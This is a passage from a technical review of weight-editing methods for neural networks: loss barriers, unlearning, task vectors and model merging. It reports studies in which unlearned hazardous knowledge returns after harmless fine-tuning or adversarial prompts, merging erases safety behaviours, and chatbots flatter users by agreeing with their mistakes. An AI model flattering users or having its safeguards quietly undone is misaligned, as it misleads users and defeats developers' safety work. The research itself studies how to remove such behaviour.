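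| Ordinary fine-tuning, low learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| The same without the barrier term | 75.8 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
| Training from scratch | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

After ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, the network scored 98.4% with the usual cue and 23.6% with a random one. In 83.4% of cases where the photograph showed something else, it still named the class that the box indicated. After connectivity-based fine-tuning, it scored 71.5% with the usual cue and 73.4% with a random one, and did no better than guessing with a random photograph. Its accuracy without cues was 74.1%, compared with 75.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, so removing the shortcut only slightly reduced its ability to recognise photographs. A developer who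 tested only on images without cues would have preferred the network that still had the shortcut.

The barrier accounts for only part of the improvement on CIFAR-10. Without the barrier term, the network still scored 69.3% with a random cue, compared with 93% with the usual cue. The term mattered more on CIFAR-100, where dropping it cut accuracy with a random cue from 36.4% to 17.5%. A barrier also doesn't by itself select the mechanism the developer wants. When Lubana and colleagues kept the barrier term and dropped R, some networks learned to avoid the answer the cue indicated. On the photographs with clothing, such a network scored 74.2% without the clothing and 40.4% with the usual clothing attached.

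The method also worked less well when the shortcut was harder to replace. When 90% of CIFAR-100 training images contained cues, the resulting network still relied on them, scoring 72.9% with the usual cue and 23.2% with a random one. All these cues were artificial and easy to separate from the photograph, while unwanted habits in a language model are rarely so easy to isolate.

The experiments suggest that a small edit connected to the original model by a low-loss path is easier to defend as harmless, but it may leave the unwanted mechanism in place and change the model's behaviour only on examples like those in the edit's training data. Crossing a loss barrier is more likely to replace the mechanism, but the local approximation to the loss may then be a poor guide to the damage. This is only a tendency, because in the linear example a flat path connects completely different mechanisms.

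The choice of capability set can make the tension worse. Accuracy on images with the usual cue was 98.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71.5% after connectivity-based fine-tuning. If the developer's capability set consisted of such images, a tight limit on loss would rule out the edit that removed the shortcut. The same can happen with a flattering chatbot. Suppose the arithmetic examples come from conversations in which the user suggests an answer and is right 95% of the time. A model that always agrees scores 95%. If an edit makes it do the arithmetic itself, with 85% accuracy, its score drops by ten points even though its arithmetic is no worse. The capability set therefore needs questions without a suggested answer, or with suggestions that are right no more often than chance.

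The developer also has to decide which changes the model should ignore. Shapira and colleagues' edit to make models resist false claims also made them less responsive to correct information. A chatbot that ignored every suggested answer would be mechanistically different from one that flatters users, but it would have lost an ability the developer probably wanted to keep.

### Language models with different strategies

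Shared pretraining doesn't always prevent barriers between language models. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early Google language model, and also studied copies that other researchers had fine-tuned. Within each task, the copies differed only in the order of the training data and, for most tasks, the initial weights of the final layer. Some pairs had large barriers between them, whereas Neyshabur and colleagues had found none between image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) also cites this contrast as evidence that linear connectivity does not always hold outside computer vision.

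One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often succeed by checking whether the sentences contain the same words, but this fails for pairs such as "the doctor paid the lawyer" and "the lawyer paid the doctor". Juneja and colleagues tested the models on a diagnostic set of such pairs, in which the second sentence never follows from the first. They also grouped the models by the loss barriers between them on ordinary validation data.

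| Juneja and colleagues' two groups of BERT models | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, ordinary validation data (%) | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| Standard deviation between models (points) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average accuracy, pairs with misleading word overlap (%) | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| Standard deviation between models (points) | 11.0 | 3.3 |

The two groups differed in accuracy by only half a point on the ordinary data, but by about 20 points on the misleading pairs. Barriers on the ordinary data therefore revealed a difference that accuracy on the same data barely showed. Sharpness, a measure of how quickly the loss rises around a model, predicted the difference much less well.

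The table also shows that models in the larger group, which had low barriers between them, varied much more on the misleading pairs than on the ordinary data, with a standard deviation of 11 points compared with 0.2. Even this group's average on the misleading pairs was well below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who knew only that a model belonged to this group would know little about how it handled misleading sentences.

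The usual barrier is measured only over the whole line between two models. Juneja and colleagues used a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any segment of that line. Between Li and Shen's largest Pythia models, the loss dips near each end of the line and climbs in between. The convexity gap would include nearly all of that climb, which the usual barrier understates. The convexity gap is useful to a developer choosing the strength of an edit because it also covers the loss between two partly edited models.

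Juneja and colleagues also trained a path of nearly constant ordinary loss between two BERT models, one of which relied on word overlap more than the other. The loss on the misleading pairs rose to peaks along this path, so some models between the two did worse on these pairs than either of them, even though their ordinary loss was about the same.

The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, the groups' average scores on the diagnostic set differed much less, at 43.6 and 42.4. On a grammar task, one model out of 48 accounted for all the substantial barriers. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer, generalised better on the misleading pairs. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of a similar size, but the copies formed no clear groups. Current language models are trained for far longer than either, so the BERT results are stronger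 evidence that barriers can reveal strategies than that they usually do.

### Removing knowledge and keeping the rest

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. The data to remove are the forget set, and the retain set represents the knowledge that should survive. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, studied paths between two unlearned versions of the same original model. If L_r is the loss on the retain set and L_f the loss on the forget set, a path φ(t) between versions θ₁ and θ₂ must satisfy

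L_r(φ(t)) ≤ (1−t)L_r(θ₁) + tL_r(θ₂) and

L_f(φ(t)) ≥ (1−t)L_f(θ₁) + tL_f(θ₂)

for every t from 0 to 1. A barrier on the retain set is a rise in loss, as before, but a barrier on the forget set is a fall, because the knowledge has come back. A behaviour edit needs the same two conditions, with the unwanted behaviour in place of the forgotten data. The lower limit has a weakness of its own, however, since a model that replies with nonsense also has a high loss.

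Cheng and Amiri tested several unlearning methods on language models and smaller classifiers, measuring 16 points on each path. They often found smooth paths between versions that differed only in their random seeds. Changing how training proceeded had a larger effect. The highest barrier averaged 8.8 when only one version saw the forget set in an order based on difficulty, and 2.2 when both did. The loss function was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the route training took through the landscape.

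They also compared models of different sizes. In this comparison, the highest barrier is the most that the forgetting scores worsen relative to the worse end of the path, averaged over those scores.

| Cheng and Amiri's highest barriers | 1 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set is 1% of the data | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Forget set is 5% of the data | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
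| Forget set is 10% of the data | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The barriers shrink as the models and forget sets grow, but Cheng and Amiri report that the smoother paths came with worse unlearning, so the smaller barriers don't show that unlearning is easier at scale. Two models that have both failed to forget can easily have a flat path between them. Cheng and Amiri also propose smoothness as a sign that a forget set is easy to unlearn, because the highest barrier was 10.3 for a set known to be easy and 18.5 for one known to be hard. A smooth path may therefore indicate either an easy forget set or failed unlearning.

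#### Flat scores with uneven behaviour

Some paths were flat on most measures but very uneven on another. Cheng and Amiri applied RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the text to forget, to a collection of news articles. Along the path between two unlearned models, the models barely changed in how well they recited the forgotten articles, answered questions about them, or answered questions about the retained articles, but a privacy score ranged from −100 to +100.

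That score measures how far a model reveals whether particular text was in its training data. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that values near zero are best, because models at either extreme leak information. A model can leak without reciting the text, for example by giving it an unusually high or low probability. Cheng and Amiri conclude that models in one basin can differ greatly in their privacy. This basin is defined by the other scores, and a developer who also counted privacy would no longer call the path flat.

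The capabilities an edit is supposed to preserve can also vary along the path. On a task of classifying interactions between drugs, one method produced a path with stable accuracy on the forget set, which measures the edit's success, but large swings in accuracy on the retained and test data.

#### The line from the original model

In the experiment closest to a behaviour edit, Cheng and Amiri measured models along the straight line from the original model, θ₀, to an unlearned one, θ_u. These models are θ₀ + t(θ_u − θ₀) for t between 0 and 1. In the notation for edits, Δ is θ_u − θ₀ and the coefficient α is t.

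The models often behaved similarly to the original along much of the line, and strong forgetting appeared only after a certain point rather than growing in proportion to t. Their ability to reproduce the text declined before their ability to answer questions about its content, a pattern Cheng and Amiri describe as suppression followed by deeper forgetting.

This limits what a developer can gain by weakening an edit. Without a barrier on the arithmetic data, halving the edit's strength at least halves the damage to arithmetic, but it may leave much less than half of the intended effect. A developer who weakened an unlearning edit to protect other abilities could end up with a model that no longer recites a text but retains the information in it, which a test for recitation alone would not detect.

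#### Connected models that respond differently to more training

Cheng and Amiri also examined straight lines between unlearned models and models retrained from scratch without the forget set. For most methods, the forgetting scores were uneven along the line, so they infer that unlearning works by a different mechanism from retraining. That inference relies on the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues. Cheng and Amiri also infer that one method, negative preference optimisation, works in a similar way to retraining because its line was smooth. This requires the converse of the conjecture, that linearly connected models have similar mechanisms. They attribute the converse to Lubana and colleagues, who leave open the possibility that models with different mechanisms are linearly connected.

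Work on small forget sets gives a practical example of differences that may not show up along a smooth line between models. Pal and colleagues found that a random 5% of the forget set could be enough for unlearning if training ran longer. On a four-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, the original model scored about 65%. After unlearning with RMU, it scored about 31% with the full forget set and 28% with the small one. On MMLU, the academic multiple-choice test, the original scored 58.5%, and the two unlearned models scored 57.5% and 56.7% respectively.

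Pal and colleagues then measured the models on the straight line between the two versions. Performance on the hazardous questions was nearly constant, so they concluded that both versions lay in the same basin. Adversarial prompts also undid similar amounts of the unlearning in each version.

Further training could still reveal a difference between the two kinds of model. Pal and colleagues tested this on models unlearned with negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to make unwanted text less likely than the original model made it. When they fine-tuned the unlearned models on small amounts of unrelated, harmless data, some of the removed knowledge returned. Sometimes it returned faster and more completely in models that had unlearned from the small forget set. They suggest that the later data can outweigh the unlearning data when the forget set is small. An edit that passes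 every test when it is made may therefore be less durable than another edit on the same flat line.

Their keyword analysis suggests one reason why a small set can be enough. Unlearning with only the words most relevant to the hazardous topic reproduced most of the effect, so the edit may depend heavily on a few prominent words. If so, high loss on the forget set is weak evidence that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

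Cheng and Amiri found that averaging several models along a path could make unlearning more resistant to this kind of relearning than the standard method did. They averaged the weights of two unlearned versions of a model and three evenly spaced models from a trained path between them. They attribute the improvement to a flatter region of the landscape, but the result comes from one test of cybersecurity knowledge. Averaging also lowered accuracy on that test from 24.1% to 21.5%, but this is weak evidence of deeper forgetting because both figures are below chance.

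#### Unlearning along a trained curve

A curve can also be used to make the edit. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, start with an original image classifier and a rough unlearned version of it. They connect the two with a quadratic curve and train its middle point to keep the loss low on retained images and raise it on forgotten ones. They then choose the point on the curve whose accuracies on the retained and forgotten images are closest to target values. In their experiments, the best model was always in the last quarter of the curve, nearest the unlearned model.

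In one test, Shi and Wang made a classifier forget a random 10% of its CIFAR-10 training images. They compared each result with a network retrained without those images, averaging the differences over four measures of accuracy and privacy. Subtracting a task vector, which moves the model in a straight line, left an average difference of 6.1 percentage points. A trained curve that ended at the same unlearned model reduced this to 3.3 points. When the goal was to forget a whole class, the straight move removed either too little or too much, even after they tuned its length extensively.

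The curve's advantage was smaller when a larger classifier had to forget 10% of its ImageNet-100 images. The straight move came within 1.04 points of retraining on average, and the best curve within 0.65. Finding the curve also takes retained data and further training, while the straight move requires only a direction and a length. On CIFAR-10, the straight move took 0.7 minutes, the curve 5.7 minutes and full retraining 106 minutes.

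## Adding and subtracting behaviour directions in the weights

The straight move that Shi and Wang compared with their curve used a task vector, the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed task vectors as a general way to edit models. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on examples of some behaviour, then subtracts the original weights from the new ones:

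τ = θ_ft − θ.

The edited model has the weights θ + ατ. Setting α = 1 gives the fine-tuned copy, and a value between 0 and 1 gives a weaker version of it. A negative α moves the weights in the opposite direction. To make a chatbot less flattering, the developer can therefore train a copy to flatter more and subtract the resulting vector. The developer can also combine several vectors, as in θ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂, without further training.

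A barrier measurement covers only the segment between the original model θ and the fine-tuned copy θ + τ. Subtracting τ gives θ − τ, which is on the same line but on the other side of θ, so the measurement doesn't cover it.

### Subtracting toxicity from GPT-2

Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They fine-tuned a copy on online comments with high toxicity scores, subtracted the task vector from the original model's weights, and ran a toxicity classifier on 1,000 of the edited model's outputs. They also measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles.

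| Ilharco and colleagues' versions of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise the loss on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8 | 16.4 |

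Subtracting the vector cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity from 16.4 to 16.9, a rise of only 0.03 in the loss. The random vector changed neither figure, so a move of this size can preserve the loss without changing the behaviour. But the Wikipedia loss is an average, so even this small rise could hide serious damage to a rare skill. GPT-2 was also never trained to refuse dangerous requests, so the experiment couldn't show whether subtraction damages safeguards.

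Ilharco and colleagues used held-out validation data, not the geometry of the loss, to choose the coefficient that sets how far to move the weights. In similar experiments on image classifiers, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, 2023) chose the coefficient that most reduced accuracy on the unwanted task while keeping 95% of the original accuracy on a control task. Because such a rule requires a good score on the control task, that score is weak evidence that the direction itself is harmless.

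Searching for a coefficient also weakens a statistical certificate. If the developer tries 20 coefficients on the same 500 arithmetic problems, the error margin for the chosen one grows from 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points, because the bound has to hold for all 20 at once. Testing the final model on 500 new problems brings the margin back to 5.5 points.

A task vector also contains everything else the model learned from the fine-tuning data. Toxic comments, for example, have their own topics and style, and subtracting the vector may suppress those too. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* therefore uses two small fine-tunes, one that induces a behaviour and one that induces its opposite, and takes the difference between their vectors. If the vectors are b + s and −b + s, where b is the behaviour and s is a shift common to both, subtracting the second from the first cancels s and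 leaves 2b. The method reduced sycophancy, but the researchers tested its side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions.

### Vectors that affect only their own task

Ilharco and colleagues also added task vectors for eight image classification tasks to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Adding two vectors preserved 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and adding all eight preserved 91.2%. A model trained on the eight tasks together preserved 99.4%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Ilharco and colleagues suggested that addition works because task vectors are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to each other). The 2026 paper points out that they never tested whether addition depends on this near-orthogonality.

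Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a condition on the model's outputs instead, called weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the output for input x, and let D_t be the inputs that belong to task t, with no input belonging to two tasks. A model is weight disentangled if, for every choice of coefficients in some range,

f(x; θ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ + α_tτ_t) when x is in D_t, and

f(x; θ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ) when x is in none of the D_t.

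Each vector then changes the model's answers only on its own task. If this held exactly for a flattery vector, and none of the questions in the arithmetic capability set were flattery inputs, the arithmetic loss would stay the same at every permitted strength, so the tolerance ε could be zero.

This is a very strong condition, but it describes the desired result without explaining how to get it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that the condition is equivalent to successful task arithmetic, so a developer still has to establish it for each model. The second line of the definition is especially hard to establish because it covers all inputs outside the listed tasks. Their measure of disentanglement leaves those inputs out. It takes inputs from two tasks and counts how often the model's prediction changes when the developer adds the other task's vector. A model could therefore score perfectly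 on this measure for two tasks and still have lost the ability to do arithmetic.

Flattery also breaks the assumption that no input belongs to two tasks. A user who asks for 17 × 24 and suggests the wrong answer 398 is both asking an arithmetic question and inviting flattery. If such questions count as flattery inputs, the definition allows the flattery vector to change their answers in any way, including to another wrong number.

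Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found little interference between pairs of tasks in CLIP near the original weights, but more once both coefficients exceeded 1. This low interference seems to come from pre-training. When they fine-tuned the smallest model from random weights, the separate copies averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks. Adding all eight vectors gave 5.5%, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%.

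### Why linearized models come closer

A linearized model replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the original weights:

f_lin(x; θ + τ) = f(x; θ) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ).

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not the loss, and it stays fixed at its value for the original weights. Adding two vectors changes the output by τ₁ᵀ∇f + τ₂ᵀ∇f, so neither vector can alter the other's effect. The vectors are then disentangled if each one's own term is zero on every input outside its task. In an ordinary network, the terms that involve both vectors would also have to vanish or cancel. Linearization removes those terms but not each vector's own term, so a linearized flattery vector can still change arithmetic answers directly.

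Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned linearized versions of CLIP and subtracted the resulting task vectors from the weights. In the smallest model, this reduced average accuracy on the unwanted tasks from 48.4% to 10.9%, while subtracting ordinary task vectors reduced it to 24.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell from 63.4% to 60.8% with linearization and 60.7% without it. In the largest model, accuracy on the unwanted tasks fell to 7.9% with linearization and 18.0% without it.

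Linearization has another useful consequence. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the network's outputs, meaning that it never bends downward, and a linearized model's outputs change in a straight line as the weights do. The loss is therefore convex in the weights too, which rules out a barrier on any straight line and for any dataset. Convexity also guarantees that subtraction has an effect. Since θ lies halfway between θ − τ and θ + τ,

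L(θ − τ) − L(θ) ≥ L(θ) − L(θ + τ).

If adding the vector lowers the loss on flattering answers by 1, subtracting it must raise that loss by at least 1. The same inequality applies to arithmetic, so if the flattery training slightly lowered the arithmetic loss, subtracting the vector must raise that loss by at least the same amount, and convexity sets no upper limit on the damage. The developer would also have to deploy the linearized model, which requires more computation than the original network.

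### What the theorems assume

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that disentanglement follows if different tasks use different internal features. The proof treats each column of a weight matrix as a feature and assumes that no feature matters to two tasks. Fine-tuning on one task then changes only columns that don't affect the output on the other, so τᵀ∇f is zero on the other task's inputs. The proof also assumes that the linear approximation holds. Liu and colleagues say that features rarely separate this way in practice, because distinct tasks can share them.

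They also prove that separated features imply orthogonal blocks of columns, and they find that the columns in a CLIP model are nearly orthogonal. This is weak evidence that the features are separate, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are also nearly orthogonal. As a practical substitute, Liu and colleagues penalise non-orthogonal columns in the weight changes during fine-tuning, and the resulting task vectors combine better. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) uses a penalty based on curvature for the same purpose.

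*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem without linearizing the network. The model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task is to determine whether a pattern μ or its opposite −μ occurs more often among the input's tokens, and all other tokens are irrelevant. The relation between two tasks is r = μ₁ᵀμ₂, which ranges from −1 (contradictory) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

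They study the model θ + τ₁ + ατ₂, which succeeds at both tasks if r ≥ 0 and α ≥ 1 − r + β, where β is a small constant. It keeps the first task and fails the second if r = 0 and α ≤ 0, or if r < 0 and α lies in a certain negative range. In these cases, the loss on the first task is at most a small constant plus |α|β, so the guarantee weakens as |α| grows. The network must also be wide enough, and the fine-tuning must use large enough batches and run for long enough.

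Li and colleagues then fine-tuned an image transformer to tell odd from even digits, using colours to make pairs of tasks unrelated, aligned or contradictory. For each pair, they searched for the α that best removed the second task while keeping the first.

| Relation between the tasks in Li and colleagues' test | Best α for removal | Accuracy on the task to keep (%) | Accuracy on the task to remove (%) |
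|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

With two possible answers, 50.3% is no better than guessing, so removal worked for the unrelated tasks. For the aligned tasks, no tested coefficient removed one task while keeping the other. For the contradictory tasks, 5% means the model almost always gave the opposite answer. A developer who wants a chatbot to stop agreeing with users' mistakes doesn't want one that reliably contradicts users, so low accuracy on the unwanted behaviour doesn't by itself show that the edit worked as intended.

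The theorem also doesn't cover removing a behaviour that a trained model already has. Its starting model has random weights and can't do either task. When the tasks are unrelated, α = 0 already counts as successful unlearning, because the model never learned the second task.

Other theorems assume that the edit moves the weights only a short distance. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) bounds the effect of adding and subtracting vectors when they are small and nearly orthogonal and the loss is smooth. *HyperFix* (2026) assumes that the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance, and shows that a linear estimate of the gradient is then off by at most M/2 times the squared distance. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) shows that after one epoch of plain gradient descent, a task vector is the negative gradient multiplied by the learning rate. Adding several such vectors is then equivalent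 to a step of joint training on all the tasks, and for longer training the paper bounds the second-order difference between the two. But joint training can damage abilities that none of its tasks cover, and the smoothness constants are as hard to establish for a large model as they were for the quadratic approximation.

By contrast, *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports that some combinations of models fail badly after merging, even though each model works well alone. The paper attributes this to differences in the models' internal representations. It claims that if these representations are up to D apart in d dimensions, no weighted average can bring the distortion below D²d/(2(d+1)). If distortion means the largest squared distance between the merged representation and an original one, this value is the minimum for the worst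 arrangement of representations. For two representations D apart, the midpoint is at a squared distance of D²/4 from each, which is below the stated limit whenever d is greater than 1.

### The cost of two edits together

Suppose that a developer applies an edit u to reduce flattery and another edit v to reduce toxicity. In the quadratic approximation, the slope terms simply add up, but curvature makes the edits interact:

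½(u + v)ᵀH(u + v) = ½uᵀHu + ½vᵀHv + uᵀHv.

Suppose uᵀHu and vᵀHv both equal 2, so that each edit alone raises the arithmetic loss by 1. If uᵀHv = 1.5, applying both edits raises it by 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5. If uᵀHv = −1.5, applying both raises it by only 0.5, because each edit partly cancels the damage from the other. If the loss may rise by at most 1, either edit alone is acceptable in both cases, but the pair is acceptable only in the second.

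Two edits can interact this way even if they are orthogonal. The vectors u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) are at right angles, but they give the 3.5 in the example when the Hessian has 2 in both diagonal positions and 1.5 in the other two. The interaction disappears only if uᵀHv is zero, which depends on the curvature of the arithmetic loss as well as the angle between the edits.

If the loss curves upward in every direction, uᵀHv in this example must lie between −2 and 2, so the pair raises the loss by between 0 and 4. More generally, k edits that each raise the loss by c can together raise it by up to k²c. A developer who knows nothing about the interactions would have to limit each of five edits to 1/25 of the total increase they can tolerate. A developer who has the vectors would do much better to compute uᵀHv directly or test the combined model.

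*AdaRank* (2025), which studies how to select parts of task vectors for merging, derives the same interaction term. In its measurements, the interaction was strongest between the largest components of two task vectors. But for single components, the slope term affected the overall change in loss more than curvature did. A developer should therefore measure the slope along each edit as well as the interaction between edits.

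### Edits to a few components

A developer can also find an edit direction without fine-tuning. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a steering vector v, the average difference between a layer's outputs when the model shows a behaviour and when it doesn't. Existing steering methods add such a vector to the model's internal signals every time it runs, whereas Steer2Edit uses it to edit the weights of individual attention heads and neurons once.

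Each component multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. The method changes W by

ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ,

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and k̂ is Wᵀv̂ scaled to length 1. With this choice of k̂, the edit multiplies whatever the component already wrote along v̂ by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖ and leaves the rest of its output alone. The coefficient λ is positive for components whose average output points along v̂ and negative for those that point against it. It is zero where the alignment is below a threshold, so many components can stay unchanged.

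Sun and colleagues prove that an edit of this form must write along v̂ to leave the rest of the component's output unchanged. The guarantee covers only that component's immediate output. Later layers process the output further, and the theorem doesn't limit how much the model's answers to arithmetic questions change.

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with steering methods at matched performance on unrelated tasks. Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering method by 17.2% on refusing harmful requests and 9.8% on preferring true answers, and it shortened reasoning by a further 12.2%. For the safety and truthfulness edits, they measured unrelated performance as the average accuracy on GSM8K, a programming test and a common-sense test. The two methods scored equally on this average, though both could still have scored below the original model. The average can also hide a fall in arithmetic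 accuracy, but Sun and colleagues report the results for each test separately.

In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël found an even more concentrated edit. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple parts, ordered by strength, each of which reads one direction and writes another. In ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights, shrinking the strongest part of a single matrix reduced sycophancy. A companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, reports that the reductions ranged from 31 to 77 percentage points and that strengthening the same part increased sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs. As Noël had predicted from the weights, the edit failed on Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the behaviour was spread over many parts.

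The side effects depended on the strength of the edit. On Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small Google model, the edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning, but aggressive shrinking caused nonlinear losses of capability. Noël proposes keeping the strength far below 1/SNR, where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio computed from the layer's weights. This criterion held across several model families and is easy to check before running any tests. But the limit depends only on one layer's weights, so it is the same for every set of capabilities and can't specify how much arithmetic the model may lose. Lower sycophancy also doesn't show that the edited models still accept correct information, since Shapira and colleagues' models accepted it less readily.

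### Merging models to keep them safe

Fine-tuning a chatbot for a new task often weakens its refusals. A simple remedy, which needs no extra safety data, is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning. In 2025 experiments on several tasks and models, this limited the loss of safety while still improving performance on the new task.

In terms of task vectors, the average of the original and fine-tuned weights is θ + ½τ, the same edit at half strength. The quadratic approximation suggests why this can work well. If the safety loss is quadratic with its minimum at the original model, and the task loss is quadratic with its minimum at the fine-tuned model, then the model halfway between them has three-quarters of the improvement on the task and only a quarter of the damage to safety. The real loss may behave differently, as with the unlearned models of Cheng and Amiri, in which strong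 forgetting appeared only after a certain point on the line.

*SafeMERGE* (2025) trains a second copy of the model on safe responses and merges it into the fine-tuned model only in the layers that have moved away from safe behaviour, with little or no loss of usefulness. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) combines the weight changes from safety training with those from training in medicine or finance. The merged Llama 3 models became substantially safer and lost little or nothing on tests in their own field. These tests don't measure damage to abilities outside that field.

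Merging can also destroy a safety behaviour. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model from Google. One copy learned to grade how harmful medical prompts were on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse harmful prompts. The researchers then merged the copies, giving each equal weight, in four ways: plain averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES. SLERP follows an arc instead of a straight line, and gave almost the same results as plain averaging. TIES drops small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts between the vectors. DARE-TIES does the same after first dropping changes at random.

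| Choudhary and colleagues' models | Correct harm grade (%) | Refuses adversarial prompts (%) | Answers harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

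All the merged models kept most of their ability to refuse but lost almost all of their ability to grade harm. A developer who tested only refusals would have considered the merges successful. The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.011, but this didn't protect the weaker behaviour.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to the length of the refusal vector, which was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer. To test this, they retrained the refusing model on 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, which made its large weight changes much rarer. With DARE-TIES, the merged model then graded 20.0% of prompts correctly but refused only 29.2% of adversarial ones. With plain averaging, it still graded only 10.5% correctly, and its refusal rate fell to 58.8%. Vector length therefore affects the merge, but shortening the refusal vector didn't produce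 a model that could do both tasks.

Two other explanations are worth testing. First, both vectors came from training on harmful prompts, so their tasks overlap in a way that the definition of disentanglement excludes. On the same prompt, one vector makes a grade more likely and the other makes a refusal more likely, and the model can't do both. Second, merging with equal weights halves each vector, and half of the grading vector may be too weak to produce grading even without the refusal vector. Choudhary and colleagues don't report a model with half of the grading vector alone, so their results can't separate this effect from interference.

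Merging methods designed to reduce interference haven't been more reliable than plain task arithmetic in larger tests. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) compared six methods in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, using four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For each model, they took twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions with different and sometimes conflicting purposes, merged groups of two to twelve, and averaged the results over 16 benchmarks. Only plain task arithmetic reliably improved performance, and its gains were limited. TIES and the newer methods, including three that work on subspaces of the weight matrices, usually didn't notably improve on the original model. The benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, so the comparison offers little evidence about refusals.

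The results also depend on the training method. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that every merging method it tried improved performance for a pair of models fine-tuned on example answers, but lowered it for a pair trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, found that merging other models trained by reinforcement learning worked about as well as training one model on all the tasks. The task vectors in that study had cosines of 0.06 to 0.10, so they were slightly further from orthogonal than the two Gemma vectors whose merger failed.

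## Restricting an edit to directions of low curvature

The edits described so far start from a direction that changes the behaviour, and the developer measures the damage afterwards. Another approach is to search only among edits that leave the capabilities alone:

minimise L_edit(θ + Δ) subject to |L_cap(θ + Δ) − L_cap(θ)| ≤ ε.

L_edit is the loss on examples of the desired behaviour, such as replies that correct a user's mistake, and L_cap is the loss on the capability set. To enforce the limit directly, the developer would have to keep measuring L_cap during training, on a dataset that is usually much larger than the edit data. Curvature methods instead measure the curvature of L_cap once, at the original weights, and then confine the edit to directions where that curvature is low.

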